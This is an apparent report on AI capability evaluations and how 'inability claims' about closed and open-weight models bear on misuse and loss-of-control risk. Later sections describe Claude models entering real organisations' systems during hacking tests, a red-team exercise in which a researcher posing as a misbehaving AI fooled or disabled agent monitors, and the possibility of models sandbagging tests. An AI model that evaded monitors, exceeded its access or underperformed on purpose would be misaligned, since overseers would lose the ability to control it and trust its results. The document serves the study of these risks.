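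Developers also have stronger models than the ones they sell. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which it considered a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5" for many internal tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A finding about the best public model is enough for judging what attackers can use today. A finding that Model 2 couldn't do something would also be some evidence about what attackers will be able to use in a few months.

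An inability finding is most convincing when the model fails at something easy. Wallace and colleagues made this point about the simulated networks in their study of gpt-oss. A model that does badly on them probably lacks skills it would need for a real attack, though one that does well may still be below OpenAI's High threshold. But if the strongest model only just fails, a little more training or a better prompt could change the result.

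### Exceptions to the ranking

Specialised biological models are the clearest exception. Developers train them on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and at one narrow job they can be much better than a far larger chatbot. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, did work that no chatbot of its time could have done. So even if the strongest chatbot can't design some dangerous molecule, a specialised model might. When GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt such tools for SecureBio, for instance, its versions performed worse on average than the originals.

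Specialised tools don't coach beginners, so this exception matters mostly for skilled users. Evaluators can partly address it by testing the strongest general model with the best specialised tools.

Training aimed at one skill can also change the ranking. *GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 29 of ExploitGym's 869 attack-development tasks with a two-hour limit, while GLM-5.3, which shares its base model, solved 105. An evaluator could have correctly said in June that GLM-5.2 was poor at this work, but that finding would not have shown how well the model Z.ai had made from the same base two months later could do it.

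The inference from the strongest closed models held up better. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216 tasks in the same comparison, 187 more than GLM-5.2, and the extra training added only 76. But Mythos 5 had no such lead on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 fell just short of some threshold for that skill, it would have been unsafe to assume that GLM-5.3 also fell short.

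An inability finding can also be wrong because of weak elicitation, meaning the evaluators didn't get the model's best performance. CyberGym reports that one model's success rate rose from 3% when it was given the least information about each bug to 17% when it was given the most. An attacker who knows the target well may therefore get much better results than an evaluator who tells the model little.

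Epoch AI developed its cheap attacks on Firefox only after running expensive experiments. With a smaller budget, it might have reported that GLM-5.3 couldn't attack Firefox. Weak elicitation is most harmful when evaluators are testing the strongest model, because people then wrongly conclude that all the other models lack the capability too.

### How long an inability claim lasts

While no closed model can do a dangerous task, one can usually infer that no open-weight model can either. That inference fails as soon as a closed model succeeds. The inability claim for open-weight models may still be true, but it will probably last only about as long as the lag:

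date open-weight models gain the capability ≈ date closed models gained it + lag

Consider the ability to build complete browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Inability claim for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | No longer follows from the limits of closed models |
| June | GLM-5.2 comes out, and later scores 21% on ExploitBench against Mythos Preview's 57% | Still true |
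| July | Kimi K3 comes out and completes no exploits | Still true |
| August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | Expires |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | Already expired |

Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to April gives an expiry date between August and November, and the actual date was near the early end. The lag of six to ten months that AISI had measured for most of 2025 would have put the expiry date in October at the earliest, so a company that scheduled its repairs by the older figure would have been at least a month late. Z.ai's own scores gave defenders two weeks' warning, but CAISI's independent assessment came only after the weights were released.

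If a developer found today that its new model couldn't build such exploits, the finding could justify lighter safeguards on that model, but it would no longer be evidence that attackers couldn't build them.

In biology, even the start of the lag is hard to date. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped ruling out that their models could seriously help novices in May and July 2025 respectively, but as a precaution, so closed models may have gained the capability earlier, later or not yet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an October 2026 reply in which Amodei said that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This is a reason to think the capability is real or close, but it doesn't establish when models first became able to help.

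If closed models gained the capability sometime between May 2025 and October 2026, and open-weight models lag them in biology by four months to a year, then open-weight models would gain it between September 2025 and October 2027. A range of over two years is of little use for planning defences. Narrowing it would take repeated laboratory trials with both kinds of model.

### Few findings from open-weight developers

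Open-weight developers could make direct inability claims instead of leaving others to infer them from closed models. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, and Thinking Machines did it for its Inkling models, but few other developers of strong open-weight models have published anything comparable. The work is expensive because the claim has to cover versions that other people have modified. A developer trying to attract users also has more reason to advertise what its model can do.

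Outside evaluators have tested some open-weight models directly. By November 2025, METR (2025) had run capability tests on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, and AISI and CAISI have tested several newer models for hacking ability. But these evaluators often publish their results only after the weights are released. Direct tests of open-weight models mattered less when closed models were incapable. Closed developers have since stopped claiming inability at several thresholds, so testing open-weight models is now the only way to know whether those models have crossed the same thresholds.

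### When the model itself causes the harm

In misuse, a person chooses a model to do harm with and may switch to another if the first can't help. In loss of control, by contrast, a model causes harm by acting against the wishes of the people running it, for example by sabotaging their research or breaking into systems they never meant it to touch. A rival's open-weight model doesn't make this behavior any less likely.

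Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster in this way, and that all open-weight models together have a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97) = 3.97%. If the developer's model turns out to be unable to cause such a disaster, the total falls by nearly a full percentage point, to 3%. With misuse, the same finding could leave the total unchanged, because attackers would use an open-weight model instead.

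Models have already done harm that no attacker asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. Nobody set out to attack those organisations, so the harm didn't depend on which other models were available.

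Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the four incidents to failures of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The incidents are poor evidence that Claude wanted to escape human control, because the evaluators had given it a hacking task and false information about its surroundings. They are better evidence that a developer may not know everything its models have done. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

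### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It starts with an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills a model would need to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic's protections would probably prevent a catastrophe if there were some misalignment. Anthropic considers a catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use. The claim is therefore mainly about systems inside Anthropic, where an attacker's choice of model makes no difference.

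Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

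An earlier exercise helps explain why capability mattered so much. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

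Current models do much of their planning in text that monitors can read. If a later model could plan a complicated deception without writing it down, the same monitors might no longer be enough. Anthropic's safeguard claim about monitoring therefore depends partly on its inability claim.

METR's October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Still, METR was assessing evidence that Anthropic had chosen and written up, so its agreement is weaker support than an independent test would be.

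Inability is also harder to establish when the model itself might be the threat. A human attacker usually wants a model to do its best, but a misaligned model could fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it thinks. It adds that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly as models get larger.

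Anthropic's own next model could invalidate this kind of inability claim, but rivals' releases can't, since GLM-5.3 doesn't make Claude any better at deceiving Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic has already raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, a change that SiliconANGLE attributes to the hacking incidents.

Anthropic's claim about automated AI research has weakened in a similar way. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. By November, METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

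Tests are also becoming less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Developers may therefore have to give up inability claims about autonomy, as they did in biology, before anyone has shown that the models are dangerous.

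That could happen quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a safety margin that would have lasted a year lasts six months. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months. Anthropic's risk reports come out months apart, so a finding based on limited capability could be out of date before the next report.

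Open-weight models add loss-of-control risks that Anthropic's finding only partly covers. If Anthropic's strongest model can't secretly get past a good monitoring system, weaker open-weight models probably can't either. But someone running an open-weight agent on a private computer may have no monitoring system, so a much less capable model could do harm there unnoticed. It would usually have access to less valuable systems than an agent inside a leading AI company, which limits the damage from any single copy, but nobody could withdraw all the copies if the model behaved badly.

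METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. None of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models took part. Even if they had, an assessment of their internal agents would not have covered the copies of their models that other people run.
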